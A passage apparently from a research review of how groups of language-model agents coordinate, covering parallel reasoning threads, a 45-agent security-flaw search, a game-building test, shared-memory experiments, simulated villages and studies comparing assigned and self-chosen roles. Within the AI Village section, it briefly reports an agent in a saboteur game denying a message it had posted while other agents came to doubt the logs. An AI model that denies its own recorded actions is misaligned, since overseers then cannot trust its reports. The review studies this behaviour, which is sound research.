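Three or four threads did better still. Six threads did well early on but ended with somewhat lower accuracy, possibly because their combined text exceeded the length QwQ could handle. The smallest model tested, Qwen3-1.7B, strayed from the task.

The next table gives QwQ's accuracy on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems:

| Steps | Maths, one thread | Maths, two threads | Physics, one thread | Physics, two threads |
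|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 40.9% | 52.0% | 22.9% | 27.1% |
| 4,096 | 57.0% | 60.9% | 26.0% | 33.2% |
| 8,192 | 65.3% | 66.5% | 31.4% | 38.1% |
| 16,384 | 74.8% | 75.3% | 36.1% | 39.0% |

Two threads write twice as many tokens per step as one, so the rows compare results at equal time, not equal computing. With 8,192 tokens in total, two threads solved 60.9% of the mathematics problems and one thread solved 65.3%. In physics, two threads solved 33.2% and one solved 31.4%. The main benefit is therefore speed. On one graphics card, two threads took 228 seconds to produce 8,192 tokens between them, while a single thread took 417 seconds.

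The prompt alone does not explain the faster progress, because a single thread with the Hogwild! set-up did no better than an ordinary one. Rodionov and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to rate how well pairs collaborated, on a scale from 1 to 6. Pairs that could read each other's unfinished paragraphs scored higher than pairs that saw only finished ones. These ratings are a rough guide at best, because they correlated only weakly (about 0.34) with the researchers' own ratings of 100 transcripts.

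It can be hard to tell whether two threads are dividing the work or duplicating it. In one run, two threads named Alice and Bob had to find the square root of 31 × 30 × 29 × 28 + 1. Bob multiplied the numbers out, while Alice looked for a general formula by trying smaller cases. Both arrived at 869, and each then checked the other's method. The two methods were independent, but Bob's alone would have been enough to find the answer.

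### What the prompts asked for

Every Group Think thread received the same generic prompt, apart from its thread number. The prompt included instructions to make the thread's text "not redundant to the group" and to consider what the others had written, so the threads were following instructions when they avoided duplicates. But the prompt did not mention categories or assign tasks, so the division of names by origin came from the threads.

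Hogwild! gave its threads more help, through a prompt with many rules. The prompt includes suggestions to work on different parts, check each other's results or try different approaches. It also includes an instruction to stop and switch tasks immediately if a thread finds itself repeating another's work, and a sentence that one thread, Alice, might use to say so. On the project's web page, Rodionov and colleagues describe the method as having "No pre-planned subtasks, no rules, no training", which is accurate about subtasks and training but not about rules. The threads decided for themselves who would do what, but dropping duplicated work was a hand-designed heuristic.

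About every thousand tokens, the software also inserted a question into the threads' text asking whether the thread was doing redundant work. Rodionov and colleagues added it because reasoning models often focused on their own text and missed that another thread had found a mistake or already solved the problem. The question often helped. In one case, Bob replied that Alice was already computing the third term of a sequence and looked for a pattern instead. Sometimes the thread ignored the question. Accuracy at a given number of steps was lower without this prompting.

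### Coordination or coherent continuation

A thread can avoid writing "apple" twice without any notion that it has a partner. Language models learn to continue text coherently, and lists seldom repeat an item. The combined cache puts all the threads' items in view, so avoiding another thread's items may take no more skill than avoiding one's own. Hsu and colleagues compare one version of their method to filling gaps in a text. Coherent continuation could also explain why threads choose different categories. If one contributor to a document has announced English names, the next would naturally announce something else.

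This explanation works less well for long mathematical solutions. The Hogwild! threads needed regular reminders, which should not have been necessary if seeing the text were enough to prevent repetition, or if each thread were planning around its partner. One possible reason for the difference is that the next item in a list depends on all the earlier items, whereas the next line of a derivation depends mostly on the line before it.

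Remarks about other threads are weak evidence of strategic reasoning. Bob's reply about the third term closely follows the behaviour the prompt described. One Group Think thread acknowledged Thinker 4's work and then duplicated it, so such remarks don't always guide what a thread does next.

Some experiments could help separate the explanations. Researchers could show a thread the same list twice, labelled once as its own earlier work and once as another thread's. If it avoided repeats equally well, then avoiding repeats would not require representing a partner. They could also remove the instruction to avoid redundancy, or use a task that requires two threads to do the same thing, like the heavy balls that needed both agents. Neither paper reports these tests. For the lists, coherent continuation and the instruction to avoid redundancy are enough to explain the results.

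The division into categories counts as emergent under either explanation, because no instruction described it. It is weaker evidence of role specialisation, since each division lasted for only one list and nobody tested whether a thread would take a similar part in the next task. Hsu and colleagues also did not check how often independent threads choose different categories by chance.

### Whether training produced more

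Hsu and colleagues regarded their results as a starting point. They wrote that future systems would need threads that take on changing roles, balance exploration and exploitation across the group, and develop "game-theoretically optimal behaviors", but they tested none of these abilities. They thought hand-designed heuristics were unlikely to produce such behaviour fully, so they proposed a program that would generate examples of good collaboration for training. They suggested that learning from these examples might be no harder than learning to follow a new set of instructions.

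Cesa and colleagues at Qualcomm AI Research carried out a version of this proposal in 2026. They had one large model play two, three or four assistants working together on a mathematics problem. From about 50,000 of these conversations, they kept 4,797 in which every assistant was right and the assistants referred to one another often enough. They then trained a smaller, 7-billion-parameter model on the conversations they had kept, letting its threads read one another. For comparison, they trained the same model on groups of correct and incorrect solutions that it had written independently.

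The table shows average scores on four mathematics tests. Each score is based on a majority vote among four answers, so the number of answers is the same however many threads can read one another:

| Training | One thread | Two threads | Four threads |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.1 | | |
| Conversations between assistants | 56.3 | 57.5 | 57.9 |
| Solutions written independently | 63.0 | 63.9 | 64.1 |

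Most of the improvement appeared even when each thread worked alone. Letting four threads read one another added only 1.6 points after training on conversations and 1.1 after training on independent solutions. Training on independent solutions worked better overall, which Cesa and colleagues attribute to that dataset's larger size, about 15,000 groups. The comparison gives little sign that examples of collaboration produced a new ability, but it doesn't show that they are useless, because the datasets differed in size.

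Human design also shaped the conversations. The prompt used to generate them included instructions for the assistants to avoid duplicating work and to switch tasks if they did, along with nearly the same sample sentence as the Hogwild! prompt. If a model learned from these conversations to divide work, that behaviour would come partly from the prompt. The study measured correct answers and did not test for roles, exploration or stable strategies.

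It also tested the earlier methods without training. With Hogwild!, the 7-billion-parameter model's score on MATH500 fell from 86.3 to 70.4, and its scores on the other three tests fell too. Cesa and colleagues caution that the original study used different models, and that a limit of 4,096 tokens may have hurt Hogwild!'s long answers. With a Group Think arrangement, the majority-vote score hardly changed, but the average accuracy of individual answers fell from 42.6% to 25.5% because many answers were corrupted. Models may therefore differ considerably in their ability to use another thread's text.

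Another method uses rewards to train the connection between threads. In *Generalized Parallel Scaling with Interdependent Generations*, Dong, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2025) added small attention layers that let each thread use what the model is computing for the others at the same step. A 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 33.6% to 37.8% with reward training alone and to 39.4% with the layers added. But every thread wrote a complete answer and received a reward for its own result, so the threads had little reason to divide the work.

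Designers can also build shared exploration into the model's software. In *Large Language Models Explore by Latent Distilling* (2026), a small extra network learns from all the threads while they write and makes a thread less likely to follow a pattern that another has already explored. As with MACE, the exploration comes from the added mechanism. *Multi-Stream LLMs* (2026) also changes the model, so that it produces a token for each of several streams in a single pass.

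Neither Cesa and colleagues nor Dong and colleagues report that training led threads to specialise. The evidence for specialisation is better in agents that exchange whole messages. Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026) report in *s3* that training such agents on a team reward produced complementary roles and cut repeated work by nearly 50%.

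## Large groups that share a forum or a world

Parallel threads can read everything the others write, but dozens of agents working for hours produce too much text for that. Each agent has to choose what to read and what to share. Groups this large usually coordinate through a forum, a code repository or a simulated world.

### Forty-five agents looking for software flaws

In its August 2026 report, Anthropic describes a search for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. Forty-five agents received the same prompt and shared a forum, and each had its own virtual machine. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate arbiter agent decided whether each reported flaw was new and valid. For comparison, Anthropic ran agents that worked independently and told each one where in the code to look.

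These are the results for the model Claude Mythos Preview:

| | Group with a forum | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 266 | 21 |
| Tokens used | 27 million | 6.5 million |
| Flaws per million tokens | 9.9 | 3.2 |
| Flaws per million tokens, core directories only | About 5 | 3.2 |

The group found almost 13 times as many flaws as the independent agents but used about four times as many tokens, so it found about three times as many flaws per token. Anthropic had told the independent agents to focus on each project's core directories, and roughly half of the group's finds were outside them. Within the core directories, Anthropic considers the two methods comparable in tokens per flaw. The last row of the table is a rough estimate because it halves the group's finds but counts all of its tokens.

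Much of the group's advantage may therefore come from its freedom to look anywhere. A fairer comparison would give 45 agents the same freedom and the same number of tokens, but no forum. Without such a run, it is unclear how much the forum contributed.

The two methods found only 12 flaws in common, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they are largely complementary. Most of the flaws the group found were never reported by the independent agents, so the group did more than speed up the independent search. But the independent agents found only 21 flaws in total, which limited the possible overlap, and the group found more than half of those 21. The independent agents added just nine flaws to the group's 266, so there is little evidence that they were good at finding a different kind of flaw.

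Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, also concludes that the two methods find similar numbers of flaws per token. If a flaw is contained in one piece of code, an agent that reads only that piece can find it. Communication could help more if one agent asked the others to check their own sections for a type of flaw it had just found.

Anthropic reports that the agents in the group built their own tools and "learned to specialize in particular types of vulnerability discovery". Since all the agents had the same prompt, this would be a good example of emergent roles. However, the report gives no measure of the specialisation, such as how many flaws of each type each agent found or how long an agent kept looking for the same type.

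Some agents could look like specialists by chance. The group averaged about six flaws per agent. If flaws came in three equally common types and each agent found six at random, about 30% of the agents, or 13 or 14 of the 45, would still find at least four of the same type. An agent might also find mostly one type because that type was common in the project it worked on. Researchers could check for both explanations by shuffling the finds among agents that worked on the same project, much as Riedl shuffled guesses.

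The number of flaws found depended heavily on the model. A group of Claude Opus 4.8 agents found 41, but comparing models this way does not separate skill at coordinating from skill at finding flaws.

### Building a game in twelve hours

Agents can look for flaws independently, but when they build a computer program, their parts have to fit together. To test how well agents do this, Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 of them to build a text-based open-world fantasy game playable in a web browser. Each group had 12 hours, a forum and a shared code repository. Anthropic tested five of its models and used two measures of how well the agents worked together.

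The merge rate is the share of pull requests that the group had merged by the end. A pull request is a proposal to add changes to the main copy of the code, and merging accepts it. If two agents rewrite the same lines, the software cannot combine their changes automatically, and someone has to resolve the conflict. The number of pairs of agents that could conflict rises from 45 in a group of 10 to 3,160 in a group of 80.

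Code sharing measures how much an agent works on files that others also write. For each file, Anthropic calculates the proportion that other agents wrote. It then averages these proportions, giving more weight to files to which the agent contributed more. Suppose an agent wrote 90% of a file for combat and 10% of an equally long file for maps. Others wrote 10% of the combat file and 90% of the map file, so a plain average would be 0.5. The weighted score is

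0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18

A small edit to another agent's file therefore adds little to the score. An agent that never touches a shared file scores 0, and one that makes only small contributions to other agents' files scores close to 1. Anthropic reports the score of the median agent in each group.

| Models | Pull requests merged | Code sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Few, and far fewer in larger groups | Agents worked on the same files, but their changes often conflicted |
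| Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview | Most | Very low, because the median agent wrote nearly all of its own files |
| Sonnet 5 | Most | Relatively high |

The older models opened many pull requests but often abandoned one once it conflicted with another. In groups of 80, Sonnet 4.6 agents opened 876 (about 11 each) and Opus 4.6 agents opened 980 (about 12 each).

Anthropic argues that Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts "only by hardly working together at all". Low code sharing can also be a sensible division of labour, because programmers often work on separate parts of a program to stay out of one another's way. Neither measure tests whether the parts fit together, which would distinguish the two explanations. There is no sign in the finished games that they did. In every version, the games failed to run at a speed people could follow, had confusing interfaces and were very hard to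 learn.

Anthropic also varied how much organisation its prompts supplied. The basic prompt told agents to form teams and work together. Another specified the kinds of team, such as core programming, artistic direction and play testing. A third named one agent as chief executive and told the others to take assignments from it. Anthropic reports that the prompts "did not make much difference", but it averages both measures over all three, which would hide any smaller effects.

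Several things could explain this. The basic prompt already asked for teams, so Anthropic compared different kinds of organisation and did not test whether organisation helps at all. The games were also so poor that any difference between prompts would have been hard to detect from their quality. And naming a team or a leader does not teach agents to resolve conflicting changes or to recognise an enjoyable game. Anthropic blames the poor games on the models' taste, and an agent acting as chief executive would have the same taste because it runs on the same model.

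Agents can build on one another's code more easily when a scorer measures whether a change helped. *CORAL* (2026) describes four agents that shared their work while trying to make a program run in fewer processor cycles. In 36% of their 596 attempts, an agent started from another agent's version. These attempts improved the score 17% of the time, compared with 9% for all attempts, and produced 66% of new records. The agents may have borrowed mostly when another agent had promising code, so the figures do not prove that borrowing caused the higher success rate. On a puzzle about fitting shapes together, the agents seldom copied code but used one another's notes and skills in 87% of rounds.

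The four agents showed little sign of roles in the program task. Each made 130 to 165 attempts and 10 to 16 improvements, and all independently reached the same best score. The average overlap between two agents' strategies was 0.43. *CORAL* infers that more than half of each agent's strategy vocabulary was unique, but this does not follow from a pairwise average, because the other three agents could each share a different part of that agent's vocabulary.

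### When many agents have the same idea

In an early version of the game experiment, 30 agents based on one model started at the same time. Eighteen of them created a branch, a separate working copy of the code, with the same name, "mvp-game-loop", although they could have chosen any name. Two of the 30 agents picked at random would both have used that name 35% of the time.

Anthropic found similar conformity elsewhere. In a writing workshop with no guidance on subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked a group of agents to work together and each create something impressive, more than half built either a ray tracer (a program that renders images by simulating light) or a compiler that can compile its own code. Agents with similar projects then failed in similar ways.

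Anthropic's explanation is that agents differ only in their model, surrounding software and context, so they will act alike when all three are the same or similar, even if they have a huge range of options. It adds that agents outside the laboratory will probably vary more, because their contexts and models will differ. In the same report, the agents that flooded the job queue and those that matched prices to the penny also acted alike, although incentives could explain their behaviour too.

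The agents that chose the branch names started simultaneously and had no earlier activity to read. Like two parallel threads that both write "apple", they could not see each other's choices. Staggered starts might have prevented some of the repetition. The agents that built ray tracers and compilers could communicate, but they still converged. They may have had no reason to avoid this, since the request for something impressive did not penalise a second ray tracer. In the search for software flaws, by contrast, the arbiter accepted only new finds, so an agent gained nothing by repeating another's discovery.

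Agents can also converge when they start with different information. Anthropic tested groups of four that had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts known to all four favoured the wrong option, but individual agents held other facts that should have settled the choice in favour of the right one. After discussion, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with only 17% to 36% for groups of the other models. Those groups did worse than the 50% expected from guessing because the shared facts misled them. A single agent given all the facts was almost always right.

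This result shows that differences between agents help only if the group uses them. Each agent had something unique to contribute, but most groups settled on what everyone already knew. Anthropic notes that human groups often do the same, because people never mention what only they know or don't insist on it once a consensus has formed.

### Coordinating through traces in a shared store

Agents do not always need a designer to set up a forum for them. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) describes how agents in an OpenAI evaluation organised themselves through a message board in July 2026. The paper also reports a controlled experiment that tests whether agents will use a shared store when nobody has told them it is shared.

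Four agents received short arithmetic tasks and a store where they could save and read values. Two of the tasks were halves of one problem. In one run, an agent had to add up the digits of 861298, which gives 34, and another had to add up the digits of 659838, which gives 39. Both then had to report the product of the two sums, 1,326, but neither knew the other's number. The prompt described the store as a place to keep intermediate work and never mentioned other agents.

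The two agents looked in the store and found it empty. Each saved its half under the task's symbol for it, looked again, and found an entry for the missing half. Both read the entry and submitted the right answer. This way of coordinating, in which one agent's traces in the environment guide another's actions, is called stigmergy. Biologists first described it in termites building nests.

With a shared store, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra agents solved the joint problem in 49 of 50 runs, and in 47 of 50 in a second version of the experiment that another researcher rebuilt from a written description. When each agent instead had a private store with the same tools, they solved it in none of 50 runs in either version, so the shared store was necessary.

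An instruction in the prompt to "check your workspace again before submitting" was almost as important. When the researchers removed it, the number of runs in which any agent read another's entry fell from 50 of 50 to 1 of 50, in both versions. Without it, the agents looked at the store at the start, when it was empty, and did not look again. The instruction doesn't mention other agents, but it made each agent look again after a partner had written something.

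Some of the nine models never saved an intermediate result, while others always did. But when an entry from another agent was available, the agents read it in 493 of 501 runs. Abrahamsson and colleagues caution that using another agent's output is different from intending to communicate. The entries didn't name their author, so an agent could have mistaken its partner's value for its own saved work. The researchers also divided the problem in advance, so the experiment shows how agents can combine complementary work but not how they might divide it themselves.

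### Worlds without a fixed task

Open-ended simulations leave that division to the agents. van Duijn and colleagues explain that researchers use such simulations to study what structure emerges from local interactions, rather than how well agents perform within a structure set by a designer. Because the agents talk to one another in ordinary language, researchers can read their exchanges and easily recognise familiar roles, but they may also see roles that aren't there.

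*Project Sid* (2024), a report from the company Altera.AL, placed agents in the building game Minecraft. In SwarmWorld, by Pal, Wang and Buehler, agents built technology in a simulated environment. Envisioning's *SwarmWorld* (2026) summarises the results. In *Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems*, Jones and Hauert (2026) gave three agents little more than a store whose contents decayed. The AI Village is a long-running public project in which agents use real computers and websites. Kozobarich reports on it as an outside observer in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*.

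| World | What the designers supplied | How roles were identified | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Project Sid* | The same personality, a common village goal and the locations of resources | GPT-4o inferred them from agents' stated goals | Agents without the module for social awareness |
| SwarmWorld | Fixed types of action, materials and a simulator, but no roles | Four types of activity: exploring, building, caretaking and coordinating | The best result from isolated searches |
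| Jones and Hauert | An instruction to explore and play, and tools for messages and storage | Asserted, not measured | Shuffled versions of the agents' text |
| AI Village | A goal for each period, a shared chat and memory files | An observer's account | None |

### A village in Minecraft

*Project Sid* ran groups of 30 agents for 20 minutes at a time. All the agents had the same personality and the same goal, which was to survive and create "an efficient Minecraft Village". Every 5 to 10 seconds, each agent wrote itself a new social goal, based partly on its profiles of what the others were doing. After the run, GPT-4o read successive batches of each agent's goals and assigned the agent a role, such as farmer, miner, engineer, guard or blacksmith.

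The agents took on different roles and mostly kept them through the run. When the researchers removed the module that profiled other agents, roles became more alike and changed often. They measured the spread of roles by entropy, which is 0 if every agent has the same role and about 2.6 bits if 30 agents divide evenly among six roles. Entropy would be just as high if agents kept exchanging roles, so the record of each agent's role over time is better evidence of specialisation.

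The control strengthens the evidence for specialisation. A language model asked to name roles will probably find some in any group, but the same procedure found much less specialisation without the social module. The control does not fully separate the agents' behaviour from the labels, because the module also influenced the goals from which GPT-4o inferred the roles. Agents without it may have written goals that were harder to classify. The researchers acknowledge that some goals could fit more than one role, so an engineer might also count as a farmer.

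The agents' actions also tended to match their labels. Farmers gathered seeds and prepared land, guards built fences, and artists picked flowers. This shows that agents carried out the goals they had written, but not that the village ran better as a result, because the experiment did not compare the output of specialised and unspecialised villages.

The designers' setup also suggested some of the roles. Each agent's memory included the locations of a farm, minerals, a pasture and a forest, which readily suggest farmers and miners. The roles also depended on the common goal. Scouts and strategists appeared only in villages told to create a martial society, and curators and collectors only in artistic ones. The agents decided who did which job, since their prompts did not assign jobs, but much of the list of possible jobs came from the setting and from what GPT-4o already knew about villages.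 *Project Sid* notes that models trained on human knowledge cannot show how social institutions would arise from nothing.

Other parts of the project assigned roles to agents. In a run with 500 agents, the researchers created 20 priests and strongly motivated them to spread a parody religion, so its spread is evidence of persuasion rather than spontaneous belief.

### A society that builds technology

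SwarmWorld has a stricter test of whether a society achieves anything. Hundreds of initially identical agents choose designs, build devices and write programs to control them. A simulator, not a language model, determines whether the devices work by removing the agents from the world and testing the devices under conditions the agents have not seen.

According to Envisioning, the agents became explorers, builders, caretakers and coordinators without assigned roles, and their roles changed as the society's collection of technology matured. Agents usually reused a technology after observing an existing device rather than hearing about it from another agent. This is another example of stigmergy, through devices instead of stored numbers.

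The specialisation is harder to interpret because the agents changed roles, and many may have explored early and then moved to maintenance together. Envisioning gives no figures for how much the agents differed at any one time or how long those differences lasted.

The comparison with isolated searches tells us more about the benefit of sharing a world. The societies produced a wider and more resilient range of technology, but isolated searches remained competitive at producing the strongest device. This resembles the result for software flaws, where the group searched more widely but was not clearly more efficient in the places both methods searched. The comparison does not show what the roles contributed, because the societies differed from the isolated agents in everything they shared.

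### Three agents and a decaying store

Jones and Hauert removed almost everything except the shared store. Their agents remembered nothing from one cycle to the next. In each cycle, they received a system prompt that called them curious and creative and told them to "Explore and play!", then the cycle number and an instruction to continue their work. They could send messages and write to the store, but the letters and numbers in old entries gradually became corrupted, and the software deleted each entry after about 16 cycles.

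In ten runs of 100 cycles, the agents kept rereading, summarising and rewriting their material. Invented names and places survived far longer than any single entry. In four runs, the agents mainly added to a few large entries. In another four, they wrote structured entries for each cycle, and in the other two they created hundreds of descriptive entry names that themselves served as a memory. These differences between groups are not evidence that agents within a group had different roles.

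The paper's introduction says that the runs reliably produced role allocation, but its results measure storage habits, vocabulary and recurring themes. The groups also mixed models that behaved differently from the start. Claude and Kimi checked their inboxes in most cycles, while Gemini did so in only about a quarter. Any lasting roles could have come from these differences, so an experiment with three copies of one model would be a better test.

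The prompt was minimal but not neutral. It suggested collaboration by describing one tool with the words "Discover agents you can collaborate with". It also included the cycle number, which probably explains why almost every group came to name entries after cycles. Jones and Hauert found that the wording mattered, since agents without a directive such as "Explore and play!" tended to look around and conclude that they had nothing to do.

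As a control, Jones and Hauert compared the order of themes in each text with 100 shuffled versions. All ten texts had more long-range structure than the shuffled ones. This rules out a random sequence of passages, but a single agent continuing a story might produce text that passes the same test. The comparison also cannot show that decay caused the agents to cooperate, and Jones and Hauert propose reducing or removing decay in the next experiment.

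### The AI Village and larger forums

The AI Village began with four agents that ran for two hours a day and has grown to 27, which run for eight hours a day. The agents have included models from several companies, and the project usually gives them a shared goal for one to three weeks. Kozobarich describes the Village as closer to a field site than a controlled experiment.

Her account includes moments that look like a division of labour. When the agents discussed how people might help them in the physical world, Claude Opus 4 proposed an artwork visible from space, Gemini 2.5 reduced it to a scavenger hunt, and OpenAI's o3 started on the documentation. But each agent also praised and enlarged the others' ideas, and none took on the job of limiting the project. Within five minutes, the plan had grown to include buried time capsules, environmental sensors and activities in 24 time zones,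 and it failed because it had become too large.

They also struggled to use what earlier agents had left. They wrote guides for newcomers without directing anyone to them, and recorded lessons that they later had to learn again. A searchable history did not solve this. In the arithmetic experiment, one sentence was enough to make agents look at the store again, but those agents had only a few entries to consider, while agents with a large archive also need to know what is worth looking for.

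Agreement among agents could outweigh the written record. In a game with secret saboteurs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accidentally revealed in the public chat that it was a saboteur, then denied having done so. Another agent produced the logs, but others began to doubt them, and the agent that had first noticed the message apologised. The game assigned the saboteur role by a daily roll of a virtual die, but the agents decided whom to believe. Without a control, we cannot tell how often such episodes occur or whether a different forum would prevent them.

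Other worlds make the agents different by design. *TerraLingua* (2026) gives its agents stable personality traits, which researchers can vary to see the effect on the society. Kozobarich reports that when the designers encouraged agents to be more creative, the agents made more artefacts but spent less effort on finding resources, and their society became less stable. As with the theory-of-mind prompt in the guessing game, changing the agents' behaviour did not necessarily help the group.

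Very large forums provide more data, but their evidence for roles can be weaker. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) studied 27,269 agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and reported that they developed institutions such as government and markets within three to five days. It counted 99,952 mentions of governance and 99,379 of the economy, an average of fewer than four mentions of each per agent. Agents can mention governance without governing, and the study acknowledges that agents who appear to share beliefs may be reproducing patterns from their training data.

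*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) proposes a stricter standard for the same network. It defines socialisation as a change in agents caused by sustained interaction. A count of topics cannot meet this standard, because agents that had never read one another's posts could also write about elections and trade. Researchers would have to compare agents' behaviour before and after they interact, and check whether similar agents without the forum change in the same way.

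## Assigned roles compared with roles that agents choose

Agents in several of these large groups seemed to take on roles that nobody assigned. Without running the same task with assigned roles, it is hard to say how much this helped. Several studies from 2026 compare ways of deciding who does what, including leaving it to the agents.

### Four ways to divide the work

Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, tested eight models in groups of 4 to 256 agents. The paper reports more than 25,000 task runs, although its three series add up to 20,810. The tasks were invented business problems at four levels of difficulty, from a security review to a dispute over resources between a chief executive, a legal department and a finance chief.

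The main comparison covers four protocols, which set who chooses the roles and what each agent sees before it starts. The table gives the average quality of the results for groups of eight GPT-4.1 mini agents on the two hardest levels:

| Protocol | Who chooses the roles | What an agent sees first | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | One agent assigns them to the others | Its own assignment | 0.640 |
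| Sequential | Each agent, in a fixed order of turns | The finished work of every agent before it | 0.724 |
| Broadcast | Each agent, after all have announced their intentions | The others' intentions | 0.510 |
| Shared | Each agent, all at the same time | The roles agents took in earlier tasks | 0.503 |

A separate language model scored each solution from 1 to 4 on accuracy, completeness, coherence and readiness for use. Dochkina divided the total by 16, so quality scores can range from 0.25 to 1.

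The Sequential protocol scored 44% higher than Shared and 13% higher than Coordinator. With 16 agents and tasks from the second-hardest level, it again beat Coordinator for all three models tested, by 14% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and by about 12% for DeepSeek V3.2 and Zhipu's GLM-5. Claude scored 0.875 with Sequential and 0.767 with Coordinator, a difference of 1.7 points out of 16.

Agents in groups of eight invented 5,006 different role names, and those in groups of 64 invented 5,010. But an agent usually took a new role for each task, so the agents did not develop the lasting differences that count as role specialisation. The number of names also overstates the variety of roles, because two names can describe the same job. Agents could decline to take part if they had nothing to add. Claude did so 8.6% of the time and GLM-5 0.8%.

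### Turn order, computing and the judge

Dochkina credits the result to combining a fixed order with free choice of roles. But the fixed order also lets each Sequential agent see all the work done so far and fill its gaps, whatever it calls its role, whereas a Coordinator's agents work in parallel and never see one another's results.

Two other findings in the paper suggest that this information mattered more than the freedom. Agents under the Shared protocol also chose their own roles, and they did worse than agents with a coordinator. There was also a direct test, in which groups of eight worked with either free or fixed roles:

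| Model | Free roles | Fixed roles |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.594 | 0.574 |
| GLM-5 | 0.519 | 0.574 |

Dochkina concludes that strong models benefit from choosing their roles and weaker ones need structure. The evidence for this threshold is weak because it comes largely from these two models, and Claude gained only a third of a point out of 16. GLM-5's results are more informative, because free roles hurt it here but it gained 12% from the Sequential protocol. That gain therefore probably came from reading the other agents' work. Having agents work in sequence with assigned roles would test this, but none of the four protocols does so.

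Reading everyone's work also takes more computation. With DeepSeek, the Sequential groups used about 47,000 tokens per task, compared with roughly 28,000 for the Coordinator groups, as inferred from Dochkina's efficiency figure. Some of the Sequential groups' advantage may come from the extra tokens.

The judging could favour the chain too, because completeness and coherence make up half the score and both should improve when each agent can read and extend the earlier agents' work. Dochkina acknowledges that language-model judges may prefer longer answers, and no people rated the solutions. The smallest groups had four agents, so the experiment doesn't show whether any protocol beats one agent working alone.

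### A team of three without its role instructions

*Beyond Division of Labor* avoids some of these difficulties by using mathematics and science problems with known answers. Its standard team has a Planner that breaks down the problem, an Executor that solves it and a Reviewer that checks the solution. All three run on the same model and take turns in the same order whether or not they have roles.

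Deleting the role instructions almost eliminated the division of labour, mostly because the Planner also began giving an answer, which its instructions had forbidden. The team's first submitted answer was right as often as before with two of the three models, and about five percentage points more often with the third, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.

The roles made a difference after a wrong answer. Each team had six cycles. Whenever the third agent approved an answer, an evaluator that knew the solution marked it and, if it was wrong, returned a hint. These are the results for Google's Gemma 4 31B on 1,600 competition problems:

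| Team | First answer right | Wrong first answers later corrected | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| With roles | 80.2% | 22.2% | 84.6% |
| Without roles | 80.2% | 60.9% | 92.1% |
| Without roles or feedback | 80.2% | 5.1% | 81.3% |

With feedback, the team without roles corrected more of its mistakes in all five combinations of model and subject. The Reviewer in the team with roles seems to have been reluctant to approve answers. On problems that the Gemma team first got wrong, it submitted an average of 1.27 answers with roles and 3.20 without. In 84 of 316 such cases, the team with roles never submitted an answer and so never received a hint.

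The researchers then kept the role instructions but submitted the team's answer in every cycle, whatever the Reviewer decided. On a subset of 400 problems, the share of mistakes corrected rose from 19.8% to 61.3%, close to the 54.9% for the team without roles. This was a single run with one model, but it suggests that the Reviewer's power to withhold an answer caused the damage and that dividing the labour did little harm.

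Besides making the agents specialise, the roles reduced the number of submissions, which would be valuable if each check were an expensive laboratory test. They did not clearly help the agents use each check better. After equal numbers of verdicts, the team with roles had corrected 0.9 percentage points more of its mistakes (95% interval −1.4 to 3.3). Adjusting for a scoring error in the software raised the difference to 2.9 points, which is small but statistically significant.

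The last row of the table shows how easily such a comparison can mislead. The standard prompts inserted the evaluator's hints into each agent's role instructions, so deleting those instructions would also delete the hints. Roles would then appear to more than quadruple the rate of correction.

The agents without assigned roles mostly each did the whole job instead of choosing roles of their own. The study is evidence that a team can manage without assigned roles, at least on problems that one agent can solve alone, but it can't show whether agents would divide the work better than a person would.

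### Strategies that an agent writes for its team

In *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together*, one member of a team works out the roles by studying how the team has performed. The models' weights stay fixed, and the team records everything it learns as written instructions.

The mathematics team consisted of OpenAI's o3-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3, and it learned from 15 competition problems. It began with a simple debate and a majority vote. For each problem, o3-mini then read the transcripts and results and proposed up to three new strategies in each of six rounds. A strategy lists the phases of the discussion, who takes part in each, what they can read and which roles they have. The team tried each strategy, and if it solved the problem, the researchers tested it on five other problems. A second copy of o3-mini rejected strategies that contained answers or facts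 specific to one problem.

At the end, a selection procedure kept ten strategies that complemented one another on the training problems. The team ran all ten on each new problem, and o3-mini chose among the answers. A second team of Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-4.1 learned in the same way from 25 graduate-level science questions.

Some learned roles used differences between the models. DeepSeek's alternative derivations sometimes caught cases the others had missed, but they also contained errors. One strategy therefore lets DeepSeek contribute ideas but excludes it when the other two check them. In the science team, at least four of the ten strategies make Gemini the challenger or auditor. Gemini wrote these strategies without being told which agent it was.

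| Method | Five mathematics and physics tests | Three knowledge and logic tests |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest member alone | 48.8% | 65.9% |
| Three copies of one model with the learned strategies | 56.0% | 70.9% |
| One model playing every part, with about the same computing | 58.7% | 72.1% |
| Mixed team with the learned strategies | 66.7% | 72.8% |
| Perfect choice among the members' separate answers | 59.0% | 79.6% |

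In mathematics and physics, the mixed team scored 17.9 points higher than its strongest member. But o3-mini gained 9.9 of those points by playing every part with about the same amount of computing. The other 8 points appear to come from using different models, because three copies of o3-mini did no better than one. In knowledge and logic, the mixed team scored only 0.7 points higher than a single model playing every part.

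The mathematics team also did better than it would have by always picking the best of its members' separate answers, so some of its correct answers must have come from the extra work that the strategies added. In one case where all three models started with wrong answers, o3-mini found the right method but miscounted, DeepSeek corrected the count and Claude checked it. However, the ten strategies gave the team many more attempts at each problem than its members had alone, so discussion may not account for the whole difference.

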